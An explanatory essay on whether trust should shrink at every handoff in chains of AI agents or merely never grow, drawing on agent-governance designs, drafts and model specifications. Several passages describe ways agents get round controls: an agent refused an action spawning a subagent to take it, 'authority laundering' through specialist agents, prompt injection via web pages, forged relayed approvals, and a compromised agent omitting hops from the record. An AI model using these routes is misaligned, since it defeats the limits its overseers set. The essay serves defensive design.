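# Should trust shrink at every hop in a chain of AI agents, or only never grow?

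## What are the two rules?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running code, searching the web or sending email, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Many agents can also hand part of a task to other agents, which can hand work on in turn. The system's designer must decide how much freedom each later agent gets. One rule lets an agent have as much freedom as the agent that instructed it, but never more. The other rule reduces freedom at every handoff, so each agent has less than the one that instructed it.

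The agent that hands over a task is the caller, and the agent that receives it is the subagent. A subagent can extend the agent chain by calling a subagent of its own. The originating principal is the person or organisation whose request started the chain. Each handoff from a caller to a subagent is one hop. The first agent, which receives the request directly from the principal, is at hop 0, its subagent is at hop 1, and so on.

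OpenAI already offers such chains, in beta, to developers who build on its models. A "root" agent can create subagents, send them messages, wait for their results and combine what comes back into one answer. Independent parts of a job can then run at the same time, and each agent has to keep track of only its own part. OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of a reviewer under the root agent and a tester under the reviewer, which puts the tester two hops from whoever made the request. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree, and every agent in it can use the tools that the developer configured for the request.

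### Why an agent needs a policy on other agents' instructions

A subagent may never hear from the principal, the person at the top of the chain, so it needs a rule for how much a message from its caller can make it do. It would be useless if it gave the message no weight, but if it obeyed the message as if the principal had typed it, it would pass on every mistake made further up the chain and obey anyone who had taken over the caller.

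The companies that train the models have settled part of this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then those of the user. Tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, covers one agent instructing another. A Claude model that directs subagents has the role of an operator (a business that deploys the model) or a user towards them. Whatever the subagents send back counts as information, which the directing model can weigh but need not obey.

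Instructions carry weight as they pass down the chain, but the results sent back up do not. The two rules differ on how much weight an instruction should still carry after several handoffs.

Limiting trust matters more because agents also read material that doesn't come from their principals, such as web pages and emails. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its principal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden text in a successful attack as borrowing the human user's authority.

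An agent is compromised when its instructions no longer come from its principal. If a compromised agent calls subagents, they may have no way to tell its messages from honest ones. For that reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that no agent accept an earlier agent's output as proof of authorisation, and that the system check each privileged action again when an agent attempts it.

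### The ceiling and the decay rule

Both rules concern latitude, which is how much an instruction allows an agent to do. L(i) is the latitude of the agent at hop i. It ranges from 0, where the instruction allows nothing, to 1, where it allows everything the principal could have authorised.

The non-increasing ceiling says that a subagent's latitude may equal its caller's but never exceed it:

L(i+1) ≤ L(i)

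Because the inequality holds at every hop, no agent in the chain can have more latitude than the one at hop 0. The inequality is meant to stop an agent from gaining power merely by passing through other agents.

Per-hop decay says that latitude must fall at every hop, whatever the caller wishes:

L(i+1) = d × L(i), with d between 0 and 1

The factor d is the share of latitude that remains after one handoff. After i hops, L(i) = dⁱ × L(0). A caller could pass on less, so the formula is best read as the most a subagent can receive.

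A chain that obeys the decay rule also obeys the ceiling, since d × L(i) is never larger than L(i). The two rules disagree only when a caller passes on more than the share d of its latitude, up to all of it, which the ceiling allows and decay forbids. If d is 0.9, they disagree when a caller passes on more than 90 per cent of its latitude, up to 100 per cent.

Under the ceiling, a caller may pass on less latitude than it holds, and often should. This discretionary narrowing is normal outside AI too. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft on how people and software act on each other's behalf, observes that delegated authority rarely matches what the delegator holds. Decay makes narrowing compulsory, even where the caller, who presumably knows something about the task, sees no reason for it.

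Some rules that require trust to shrink are milder than a multiplier. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would require an agent that delegates part of its task to pass on only the "strict subset" of its resources that the part requires. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling what agents in a workflow can do with data, attaches a depth counter to every grant of authority. The counter must fall at each handoff, and an agent whose counter has reached zero can't delegate. The other terms of the grant (its purpose, the operations it covers, and the places data may go) can stay the same but must not widen.

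Like decay, these rules require something to shrink at every hop, but not everything. A caller can meet the strict-subset requirement by dropping access to a customer database the subagent never needed, while keeping the one permission the job depends on. Multiplying latitude by 0.9 lowers it for every action, including the necessary one. An argument that every handoff should remove something therefore supports a weaker rule than per-hop decay.

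### A bug fix in five hops

Suppose someone asks a system of AI agents to fix a software bug and release the patch. Six agents do the work, each calling the next, which makes five hops. An orchestrator passes the request to a planner, which breaks it into steps and calls a module lead, responsible for the part of the program with the bug. The module lead calls a coder, the coder calls a tester when the fix is ready, and the tester calls a release agent to publish the patch once the fix passes.

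In this example, the orchestrator has a latitude of 1.0. Publishing requires a latitude of 0.6 because it changes what runs on other people's machines and is hard to undo. The table shows each agent's latitude if every caller passes on as much as its rule allows.

| Hop | Agent | Ceiling | Decay, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orchestrator | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Planner | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Module lead | 1.00 | 0.81 |
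| 3 | Coder | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Tester | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 5 | Release agent | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Under the ceiling, the release agent can still have 1.0 and publish the patch, but under decay it has 0.59 and cannot. This happens even though no agent has made a mistake, no attacker has interfered, and the principal asked for exactly this action. Oddly, the tester, one hop earlier, has enough latitude to publish, while the agent whose job it is does not.

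The ceiling column shows the best case. Suppose the module lead gives the coder only 0.5, which would be sensible because a coder shouldn't publish anything. The coder and the tester can then pass on at most 0.5, and the release agent again can't publish the patch. A caller that chooses to pass on less trust limits every agent below it in the chain, including agents it never had in mind. But the module lead could have given the coder more, or the orchestrator could have called the release agent directly. Under decay, with these six agents in this order and d at 0.9, the patch can't be released whatever the callers choose.

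The numbers are illustrative, not taken from a deployed system, and small changes to them can change the outcome. With d at 0.91, the release agent would have trust of 0.62 and could publish. With d at 0.9 and one fewer agent in the chain, it would have 0.66 and could also publish. For any d below 1, however, decay can block a legitimate action solely because the chain is too long, which the ceiling never does.

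### Three things that "trust" can mean

People who defend either rule usually talk about trust, and the word covers at least three separate things in this setting.

Trust can mean permission to act. In the example, the release agent has permission if it holds the key that the software registry requires to accept a new version. Permission depends on credentials and access rights, and software outside the model can enforce it. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing delegation, the surrounding infrastructure computes each agent's permissions as the overlap between what its caller holds and what its own role allows, and the agent cannot change the result.

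Trust can also mean deference, which is how readily an agent does what a message asks, especially when the request is odd or comes without reasons. Suppose the tester's message tells the release agent to skip the usual trial on a small group of users. The release agent may have the access to skip it, but it still has to decide whether to do so on the tester's word. Deference is part of the model's behaviour, and it can depend on the stakes. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's unexplained instructions much as a new employee would follow a manager's, and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm rises.

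Lastly, trust can mean confidence that the message matches what the principal meant. The principal may have asked for a release to beta testers only, and that restriction may have been lost somewhere between the planner and the coder. The coder would then receive the wrong instruction from an honest agent that had every right to send it.

Confidence that a message was relayed accurately can change independently of authority. A word-for-word copy of the principal's request deserves full confidence, but the agent that receives it may still have no need for the registry key. A planted instruction can also arrive intact without carrying any authority. Surapani and colleagues draw a related distinction, asking designers to keep one record of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and another of where each piece of content came from. The system would check both whenever an agent tries to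 use a tool.

So an argument for lowering one kind of trust need not support lowering another. If the worry is that the words "beta testers" went missing, taking away the release agent's key would prevent the wrong release, but it would also prevent the right one and wouldn't recover the missing words. Showing the release agent the original request would recover them.

It is easy to confuse two meanings of trust, confidence in a message and permission to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that each handoff loses 3 per cent of the principal's intent, so the share lost after k hops is 1 − 0.97ᵏ, or about 14 per cent after five hops and 26 per cent after ten. This calculation concerns confidence in the message, but the proposed remedy restricts permission, by making authority at each hop no wider than at the hop before. That limits the damage a misunderstanding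 can do but doesn't correct the misunderstanding. The remedy is also only a ceiling, so authority may stay level even though intent shrinks at every hop in the calculation.

One system can reasonably apply both rules, each to a different quantity. *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for letting agents identify and vouch for one another without a central authority, narrows the scope of permission as agents delegate. It also uses the endorsements linking two agents to score how far one should believe in the other's ability, multiplying by a factor for every link, 0.5 by default. Two fully confident endorsements in a row therefore give a score of 0.25. This decay is defensible because the word of a friend of a friend is weaker evidence than a friend's. But the score measures belief in competence, which is close to how Tomašev and colleagues define trust, as the caller's degree of belief that the subagent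 can do the task within its constraints and in line with what the caller intends. This fourth sense of trust concerns the caller's view of the subagent, whereas latitude concerns what the subagent may do on the caller's word.

A single number can't preserve these distinctions. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes this point about scores for how faithfully an agent is serving its user's intent. When an agent at one company sends such a score with a request to an agent at another, the receiving agent doesn't get the conversation and reasoning needed to interpret it, and sending them would expose one company's private logs to the other. Similarly, a release agent at a second firm that received a score of 0.59 couldn't tell whether it reflected a doubt about the message, a limit on permissions, or only the length of the chain.

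## How does a non-increasing ceiling work, and who uses it?

A system that applies the ceiling compares two numbers at every handoff. One is the latitude the caller holds. The other is the latitude that the caller, or the developer who configured the subagent, requests for the subagent, which gets the smaller of the two. If r(i+1) is the latitude requested for the agent at hop i+1, then:

L(i+1) = min(L(i), r(i+1))

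Suppose an orchestrator with a latitude of 1.0 starts a four-hop chain, and the requests are 1.0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Hop | Latitude requested | Latitude received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

At hop 2 the request is smaller than the caller's latitude, so latitude drops to 0.7. At hops 3 and 4 the requests are larger, so each subagent gets its caller's 0.7.

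Applying the rule n times gives a formula for the whole chain:

L(n) = min(L(0), r(1), r(2), …, r(n))

The last agent's latitude is the lowest value set anywhere in the chain, so adding a hop reduces it only if that hop sets a lower value. If ten honest agents narrow nothing, the chain ends at 1.0, where it began, whereas decay with d at 0.9 would leave the last agent with 0.35. A designer can also split one agent's job between two, or add an agent that only forwards work, without reducing any agent's latitude.

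Length still has an indirect effect, because a longer chain has more callers who might narrow too much. If one caller in twenty cuts latitude for no good reason, a chain of five hops avoids any such cut about 77 per cent of the time, and a chain of ten hops about 60 per cent. Better callers would prevent these cuts, whereas under decay latitude falls however good the callers are.

Many systems use lists of permissions instead of a single number, and take the overlap of two lists instead of the minimum, as in the *Bounded Agents* design. For example, if a caller may read and edit files and the subagent's role allows editing and publishing, the subagent may only edit. If the next agent's role allows reading and publishing, that agent gets no permissions. A chain can therefore end with fewer permissions than its most restricted member would have had alone. But an agent whose role allows everything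 removes nothing, so, as with single numbers, a longer chain doesn't by itself reduce permissions.

### Microsoft's trust scores

Microsoft adopted this rule for its Agent Governance Toolkit, which developers use to control what agents can do. Microsoft explains the choice in *Trust ceiling propagation for delegated agents* (2026), an architecture decision record about AgentMesh. AgentMesh gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000 and uses it to decide which capabilities the agent can have. A new agent started at 500 and could climb to 1,000 through good behaviour.

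The flaw was that a child agent's score didn't depend on its parent's. A parent with a score of 300 could create a child that started at 500 and could rise further. If a capability required a score of 400, the parent couldn't use it but could create an agent that could.

Under the new rule, the parent's current score becomes a ceiling on the child's. The child of a parent at 300 now starts at 300 instead of 500, and good behaviour can never raise it above 300. When the child delegates in turn, the next ceiling is the smaller of the existing ceiling and the one requested. Microsoft describes the result as trust that can "only narrow" with depth, but trust can stay level for any number of hops if each caller requests a ceiling equal to the existing one.

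The wording doesn't specify whether an agent's current score or its ceiling limits the agents it creates. Suppose a parent with a score of 800 creates a child that starts at 500 with a ceiling of 800, and the child then creates another agent. If the child's current score sets the new agent's ceiling, the new agent can reach 500. If the child's ceiling passes down instead, the new agent can reach 800, which is above the child's score but not the parent's. Only the 500 limit fits Microsoft's starting principle that delegated authority should never exceed the delegator's own.

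The parent's score at the moment of delegation sets the child's ceiling. If the parent later misbehaves and its score falls from 800 to 200, the rule as written does not lower the child's ceiling.

Microsoft admits that even in an environment where everything is trustworthy, a child may be held back because its parent has a low score. For example, a well-tested release agent would lose capabilities if a newly installed coordinator called it. Microsoft accepts this drawback because it regards unbounded child trust as a security violation, and because operators can raise the parent's score or explicitly set a ceiling when a child needs more. The agents in the chain can't make either change themselves.

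That drawback comes partly from what the score measures. A score that an agent earns by behaving well is evidence of its own reliability, but only weak evidence of another agent's. The score still makes sense as a limit on permission, because a parent that can't be trusted with a capability shouldn't be able to direct another agent's use of it.

### Delegation as a way to gain power

The case for the ceiling is that restricting an agent is pointless if it can get around the restriction by asking another agent to act for it. Suppose a system forbids an agent to delete customer records but lets it call subagents. If one of those subagents can delete records on its instruction, the agent can have them deleted with one message. The system must therefore also limit what the agent can get done through others.

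This can go wrong without an attacker, because an agent that is trying hard to finish its job may be refused an action and then discover that a new subagent is allowed to take that action. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page could use the same route, and would only need to take over the least privileged agent in the system.

The idea comes from capability systems, an older approach to computer security in which a program can use a file or device only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. The program can give another program a copy of the token, or a weaker, read-only copy, but it can't make a stronger one. Microsoft makes this comparison itself. Passing a token along doesn't in itself weaken it, so capability systems are a precedent for the ceiling but not for trust that shrinks at every hop.

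The escalation argument justifies only a ceiling, because a subagent with the same latitude as its caller gives the caller no new power. The minimum of two numbers is the largest number that exceeds neither, so the minimum rule allows as much latitude as any rule can while still preventing escalation. Someone who wants latitude to fall at every hop needs another reason, such as the chance that an agent along the way was compromised.

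*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point for company systems, where an agent's limits include much more than one number. Under its rule, a called agent may never work under looser restrictions than its caller. When the system combines two security profiles, it applies the restrictions of both, keeps only the tools that both allow, and carries forward any requirement for human approval. The paper describes the result as the least restrictive combination that satisfies every policy involved.

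In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8 per cent of policy violations and still completed 86.9 per cent of tasks. It also eliminated the cases they had observed in which a call loosened the restrictions. These results are encouraging, but the team judged the system by its own policy model instead of a public benchmark. The system also combined the ceiling with controls on data, spending and approvals, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the protection, or of the lost task completion, comes from the ceiling.

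### Powers that don't come from the caller

An agent may have permissions of its own as well as those it inherits. AEGIS's *Delegation and Principal Chains* (2026), a draft standard from a small initiative working on access control for agents, applies the ceiling only to inherited authority. In its example, a coordinator investigating a security breach may read monitoring data and escalate alerts. The coordinator calls a forensics agent, which has separate permission to run deep scans. The coordinator can't pass on the right to change infrastructure, because it doesn't have that right, but the forensics agent keeps its scanning permission.

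Giving a specialist agent permissions that its caller lacks is often sensible, since specialists are useful because they can do things their callers can't. But it also lets the coordinator get around the ceiling by asking the forensics agent for a scan that the coordinator couldn't run itself. AEGIS calls doing this deliberately "authority laundering". The draft addresses the problem by recording the whole chain of requests, so that a policy can block an action when the request came from an agent without the authority for it.

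Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the forensics agent inherits the right to read data about one machine and has its own right to send data to internal services. It could read the data and send it to an internal service that forwards it outside the company. Neither step breaks a rule, and the coordinator may not know the route exists. AEGIS calls this mix of narrow inherited authority and broad separate authority the most important way for delegation to fail. Per-hop decay would have the same gap if it applied only to inherited latitude.

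Even the inherited part can be hard to check. In the draft's worked example, the forensics agent may query network-flow records for one machine over 72 hours, and it gives a log reader access to logs of domain-name lookups for the same machine over 24 hours. AEGIS presents this as narrowing, but the draft doesn't establish that the lookup logs count as part of the network-flow records. If they don't, the log reader can see something that its caller couldn't pass on. Comparing the time windows is easy, but a system also has to know whether one kind of record contains another.

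Under the draft's default, if a caller later loses its authority, agents further down the chain lose any authority they derived from it. This default would address the timing problem in Microsoft's rule. An operator who wants an exception must declare and justify it when the delegation is made.

A ceiling on each agent's latitude does not limit the number of agents. An agent with a latitude of 0.5 can call fifty subagents that each have 0.5, so designers who worry about total latitude also need another limit, such as a budget that runs down along the chain.

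### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Software can enforce a ceiling on credentials, but a language model also has to decide how seriously to take a message. Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts a ceiling on this kind of trust. An operator can let users change Claude's behaviour as much as the operator could, but no more. By default, users get "a bit less latitude" than operators, but an operator can remove that difference. The reduction is therefore optional, whereas it would be compulsory if trust had to shrink at every hop.

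The same roles apply when one Claude model directs another, because they depend on a party's position in the conversation, not on whether it is a person. Anthropic's guidance also covers agents that are neither operators nor users, such as one negotiating for the other side. Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous, but it needn't follow their instructions and can treat them with suspicion if they turn hostile.

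Roles by themselves don't guarantee that latitude never rises along a chain. If a user asks a Claude orchestrator for something and the orchestrator writes the instructions for a subagent, the user's request reaches the subagent from the operator's position, which normally carries slightly more trust. For the ceiling to hold, the orchestrator must ask for no more than the user was entitled to, or software must track where the request came from.

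Approvals relayed between agents raise a similar problem. Some actions are reserved, meaning they need the principal's explicit approval. A caller might tell its subagent that the principal has approved one of these, such as deleting a database. Anthropic gives guidance on a close parallel, in which text in a user's message claims to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Claude would be right to give that text no more than a user's level of trust unless the claim is verified or there is some clear sign that it is true. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. For example, if an operator has allowed swearing and a supposed operator message in the user's turn forbids it, Claude can stop swearing, since it would do that for a user anyway.

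By this reasoning, a caller's report of an approval in a chain has only the caller's authority. The report is evidence that the principal approved the deletion, and the subagent still has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. A report that the principal wants nothing deleted needs no such check. As a ceiling should, this lets a relayed message restrict what a subagent will do more easily than expand it.

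OpenAI's approach also depends on where a message appears. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI treated quoted text and the model's own earlier messages like tool output, which had no authority by default. A message could have the role of system, developer, user, assistant or tool, and there was no separate role for another agent. The application, not the model, assigned the role. A caller's message therefore had a user's authority if the developer's program delivered it as a user message, but no authority by default if the program delivered it as tool output.

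That edition also implies a ceiling. An instruction didn't apply if it conflicted with one from a higher level, so a developer could tell the model to obey a particular tool but couldn't let that tool override OpenAI's rules. Otherwise, a developer could have escaped those rules by writing instructions into the tool's output.

OpenAI has since replaced that edition, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions, including where instructions don't cover the situation. The new edition is organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the changes include an updated chain of command, which ranks instructions, and clearer guidance on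 authorisation. The newsletter writer thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". If so, a message from another agent still has no authority of its own when it arrives as tool output.

A change to the principle on side effects could matter more for chains. The principle says that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, such as files it deletes along the way. It used to be a root rule, which no user or developer could override. According to thezvi, it is now a user-level principle, so a user can override it explicitly. In a chain where callers' messages arrive as user messages, a caller might be able to override it too. The practical difference may be small, since users could already authorise many side effects, but it matters more now where a caller's message is placed.

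### The objection that length should count

The obvious objection to the ceiling is that its minimum rule ignores how many agents an instruction has passed through. A release agent at hop 10 can have a latitude of 1.0, the same as the orchestrator that heard the principal directly. By then ten agents have handled the request, and each may have misread it or picked up hidden instructions from a web page. Most people would trust a message less after ten retellings than after none.

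The ceiling limits an agent's permission but doesn't require the agent to use all of it. A release agent told to skip the usual trial can ask the principal, compare the message with the original request, or refuse. Similarly, a bank clerk who may approve transfers of up to £10,000 can still phone a customer about an odd request for £2,000.

Doubt can also respond to what a message says. Suppose an instruction to publish a tested patch to beta testers arrives after ten hops and fits the job exactly, while an instruction to email the customer database to an unknown address arrives after one hop. With d at 0.9, decay gives the patch instruction a latitude of 0.35 and the far more suspicious database instruction 0.9. Decay only sets an upper limit, so agents may still doubt the database instruction under either rule. But then the doubt prevents the leak, and decay mainly gets in the way of the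 patch.

This reply is weak because doubt depends on the model, whereas software can enforce a limit on permissions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits the same about its current models and the new Spec. A subagent may also have no basis for doubt. If it sees only its caller's message, it can't tell a well-written false instruction from a real one, and the release agent can't compare the message with the original request unless someone has given it the request. Decay avoids this problem because it reduces latitude whether or not the subagent notices anything wrong.

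## How does active per-hop decay work?

A designer who wants latitude to fall at every handoff has to decide how much to reduce it each time, and that choice determines which actions are still allowed at the end of a long chain.

### Ways to make latitude fall

The simplest version multiplies latitude by a constant factor d at each hop, leaving at most L(0) × dⁿ after n hops. Each cut is therefore smaller than the one before, and latitude never reaches zero.

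A designer could instead subtract a fixed amount c at every hop:

L(n) = max(0, L(0) − c × n)

In a chain that starts at 1.0, subtracting c = 0.1 at each hop and multiplying by d = 0.9 both give the first subagent 0.9. After that, latitude falls faster with subtraction, which leaves 0.30 at hop 7, compared with 0.48 for multiplication, and zero at hop 10.

The argument for multiplying is that losses compound. Varyon models how delegation erodes alignment with seven agents that each preserve 95 per cent of what their caller intended, which leaves 0.95⁷, or 69.8 per cent, at the end. Subtracting five points seven times would leave 65 per cent, because it would measure each loss against the original intent instead of what remained. But this calculation and a similar one in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* are about intent, so a designer needs a further reason to apply the factor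 to permissions.

Where latitude is a list of permissions, decay can take the form of a demand that the list get shorter. If P(i) is the set of permissions at hop i, the rule is:

P(i+1) ⊊ P(i)

A subagent must have fewer permissions than its caller, and none that its caller lacks. The rule doesn't specify how quickly permissions must shrink, so a caller with forty can comply by dropping one. But it does limit how many hops they can last. If the first agent (hop 0) has N permissions, the agent at hop i has at most N − i, so no agent past hop N − 1 has any. A permission that the job needs can reach hop N − 1 only if the callers drop all the others first.

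Under this rule, an orchestrator whose only permission is to publish a patch can't hand publication to anyone, because the subagent's list would have to be empty. Security designers usually want the first agent to hold only the permissions its job requires, but here they would have to give it a spare one to drop. The chain's maximum length also depends on how finely the list divides permissions. In Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for its toolkit, permission to read one kind of data counts as narrower than permission to read everything, so a single "read everything" entry could shrink many times before it disappeared.

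A depth limit is the extreme case. Latitude stays whole up to hop k and then vanishes:

L(n) = L(0) if n ≤ k, and 0 if n > k

Each hop multiplies latitude by 1 until one hop multiplies it by 0. Strictly, this breaks the decay rule, because latitude doesn't fall at the early hops. But it still has decay's main feature, which is that the chain's length alone can remove latitude.

Depth limits are common. OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, has a default limit of five levels, which a user can lower (*Nested sub-agents and authentication*). Microsoft's specification has default limits of ten for delegated identities and five for chains of permissions. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe a bound K. A subagent cannot delegate when K = 0, and one more hop is allowed when K = 1. Sato (2026), in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, uses a counter that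 must fall by at least one whenever an agent creates another, and *DelegateGuard* uses a similar counter. These limits also stop agents from creating further agents without end, so their popularity is weak evidence that designers distrust the later agents in a chain.

### How far an instruction can travel

Reach is the largest number of hops after which a decaying chain still has enough latitude for a given action. If the action needs a latitude of m, the chain can carry it for n hops as long as:

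L(0) × dⁿ ≥ m

Dividing by L(0) and taking logarithms gives n × ln d ≥ ln(m / L(0)). Since d is below 1, ln d is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≤ ln(m / L(0)) / ln d

Reach is the largest whole number that satisfies this. For an action that needs 0.6 in a chain that starts at 1.0, the right-hand side is 4.85 when d is 0.9, so reach is four hops. When d is 0.95, it is 9.96, so reach is nine hops, because trust at the tenth hop is 0.599, just below the required 0.6.

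| d | Reach if the action needs 0.3 | Needs 0.6 | Needs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 23 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 119 | 50 | 10 |

Halving the loss per hop roughly doubles the number of hops allowed. The formula is simpler when each hop subtracts a fixed amount c. The number of hops is then (L(0) − m) / c, rounded down, where L(0) is the starting trust and m is the minimum trust required. With a starting trust of 1 and a minimum of 0.6, this allows four hops when c is 0.1 and eight when c is 0.05.

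A designer can also choose d based on the longest chain that has to work. For an action that needs latitude m to be allowed after n hops, d must be at least (m / L(0)) to the power 1/n. If the action needs 0.6 and the chain has twenty hops, that is about 0.975. The first subagent then keeps 97.5 per cent of the original latitude and the third keeps 93 per cent, so a constant factor that works for long chains restricts short ones little more than the ceiling does.

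### "Strictly fewer" and "no more than"

An O'Reilly article on delegation in multi-agent AI calls for every subagent to receive strictly fewer permissions than its caller, "never the same set". It adds that almost no current tooling enforces this by default.

The author's reason is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. In one example, a bank's planning agent is allowed to read forecasts of the bank's liquidity. It asks one agent to draw a chart and another to review the wording. Neither needs the underlying data, which is a good reason to give them less access. But when a subagent needs everything its caller has, least privilege doesn't require the caller to hold anything back.

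Another of the article's examples fits strict decrease badly. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, which in turn asks a banking agent to transfer the money. The author wants only the banking agent to have banking authority. But if every agent must have strictly fewer permissions than its caller, the banking agent can't have a power that the bookkeeper lacks. The best defence of strict decrease is that the banking agent holds this authority in its own right, as specialists do in the AEGIS draft, and that the rule covers only the permissions callers pass down. In that case, the rule doesn't limit the one permission that can move money.

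*Delegation Without Escalation* also recommends strict subsets, arguing that authorisation "silently expands" along a chain unless every hop strictly attenuates it. But the ceiling already prevents expansion.

Sato's Internet-Draft, a working document proposing a standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), contains both rules. The introduction and the list of terms require a subagent's permissions to be a "strict subset" of its caller's. The binding rule requires only "a subset", which in mathematics can be the whole set. Two developers could therefore follow the same draft and disagree on whether to reject an exact copy of the caller's permissions. Sato's stated purpose is that no agent should acquire a capability its caller lacks, and the looser rule is enough to achieve that.

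Much of the apparent support for decay comes from the word "attenuate", which ordinarily means to weaken but which security writers often use for a rule that only forbids strengthening. An IETF draft defines "attenuating" tokens, from which a holder can derive another token that "narrows or maintains scope but cannot expand it". Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, asks that the authority at each hop be "no greater than" at the hop before. Microsoft requires "monotonic narrowing" but specifies that an exact match satisfies this. Ibrahim and Li write that delegations must progressively narrow, yet define scoped delegation as permission to act on a subset of what the delegator may do. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* defines attenuation as "the ability to delegate a smaller scope", which lets the caller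 choose whether to narrow it.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) is harder to classify. Each link in its chain "tightens or holds" its conditions and "shortens or holds" its expiry time, but "narrows" the scope. The missing "or holds" could mean that scope must shrink at every hop, or it could be loose wording.

A system with active per-hop decay rejects a subagent whose permissions exactly match its caller's. If a system accepts that subagent, it only prevents permissions from growing, whatever its documentation calls the rule.

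### A numerical factor in software

Rules that multiply an agent's trust by a fixed number at each hop are much harder to find. At least one open-source framework, Network-AI, has such a rule. According to its *trust levels*, it multiplies trust by 0.9 at every hop by default. If an orchestrator with a trust score of 0.9 calls an analyst, the analyst gets 0.81, and the analyst's subagent gets 0.729. The framework uses the reduced score to evaluate an agent's permission requests.

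This orchestrator starts at 0.9 instead of 1.0, which reduces the reach of an action that needs 0.6 from four hops to three. The example configuration also caps the chain at five hops, where trust would be 0.53. The decay factor therefore limits actions that need more than 0.53, and the depth cap limits the rest.

Network-AI's formula multiplies the parent's trust by the decay factor raised to the power of the agent's depth. It is easy to misapply because it gives the published figures only if "parent" means the orchestrator at the top. A developer who started from the immediate caller's trust of 0.81 and used a depth of 2 would count the first hop twice and get 0.656.

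Other per-hop factors for agents serve different purposes. When an agent in Microsoft's system misbehaves, agents that have worked with it lose points too, and that penalty halves with each hop, so more distant agents lose less. Microsoft's trust scores also fall by two points an hour without good behaviour, regardless of chain length. The IETF's *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (2026) uses a factor of 0.85 to rank agents by who delegates to them. Open Agent Economy's *trust graph* multiplies scores along a path, so if A trusts B at 90 out of 100 and B trusts C at 85, A trusts C at 76. Like the endorsement scores in *NostrAgent*, this number estimates an agent's reliability, and the factor depends on the agents involved.

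### Ninety per cent of what?

Taking 90 per cent of a quantity makes sense only if its scale has a true zero. Ninety per cent of £1,000 is £900, and converting to dollars before or after makes no difference. Ninety per cent of 20°C is 18°C, but 20°C is also 68°F, and 90 per cent of that is about 16°C. Percentages fit a list of permissions even less well, since nobody can say what 90 per cent of "may edit and publish" would be.

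Defenders of decay can answer that latitude is a score, not a list. But the score may record only an order, for example that publishing a patch needs more latitude than testing one, and any other numbers in the same order would then do equally well. If a designer squares every number on the scale, full latitude is still 1.0 and the actions keep their order, but the latitude needed for publishing falls from 0.6 to 0.36. With d at 0.9, the reach then grows from four hops to nine, although the agents and the action have not changed.

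The ceiling gives the same answer on both scales because the smaller of two numbers is still the smaller after squaring. It needs only an ordering, while decay also needs a unit of measurement. Ibrahim and Li observe that comparing scopes requires an ordering specific to each domain, so even that can be difficult to establish.

One reply is to apply decay only to quantities that have a true zero, such as money, running time or the number of actions. The htekdev agent harness allows the first agent 20 rounds of tool use, then 10, 5 and 3 at successive depths. In *Bounded Agents*, the budgets for computing cost and irreversible effects can only decrease along the chain. These numbers are meaningful, but they limit how much an agent does, not which actions it may take, so an agent with three rounds left can still use one to publish a bad patch.

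A stronger reply treats latitude as the probability that an instruction is what the principal wants. Zero then means no chance at all. If each hop independently leaves the instruction intact with probability d, the probability after n hops is dⁿ. The threshold gets a meaning as well. If acting on a genuine instruction brings a benefit B and acting on a false one does harm H, acting is worthwhile on average when p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

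p ≥ H / (B + H)

A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a harm one and a half times the benefit.

This gives the factor a sound basis, but it changes the rule. The value of d has to be measured, and it may differ from hop to hop. New evidence can also raise the probability. If the last agent in a chain can read the principal's signed request, its confidence should return almost to 1 however many agents came before it, but compulsory decay doesn't allow that.

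### Who counts the hops?

Decay works only if a trustworthy party counts the hops. Suppose a chain has five hops but its record shows three. With d at 0.9, the last agent gets a trust score of 0.73 instead of 0.59, so an action that needs 0.6 goes ahead. A compromised agent would have an incentive to leave hops out of the record.

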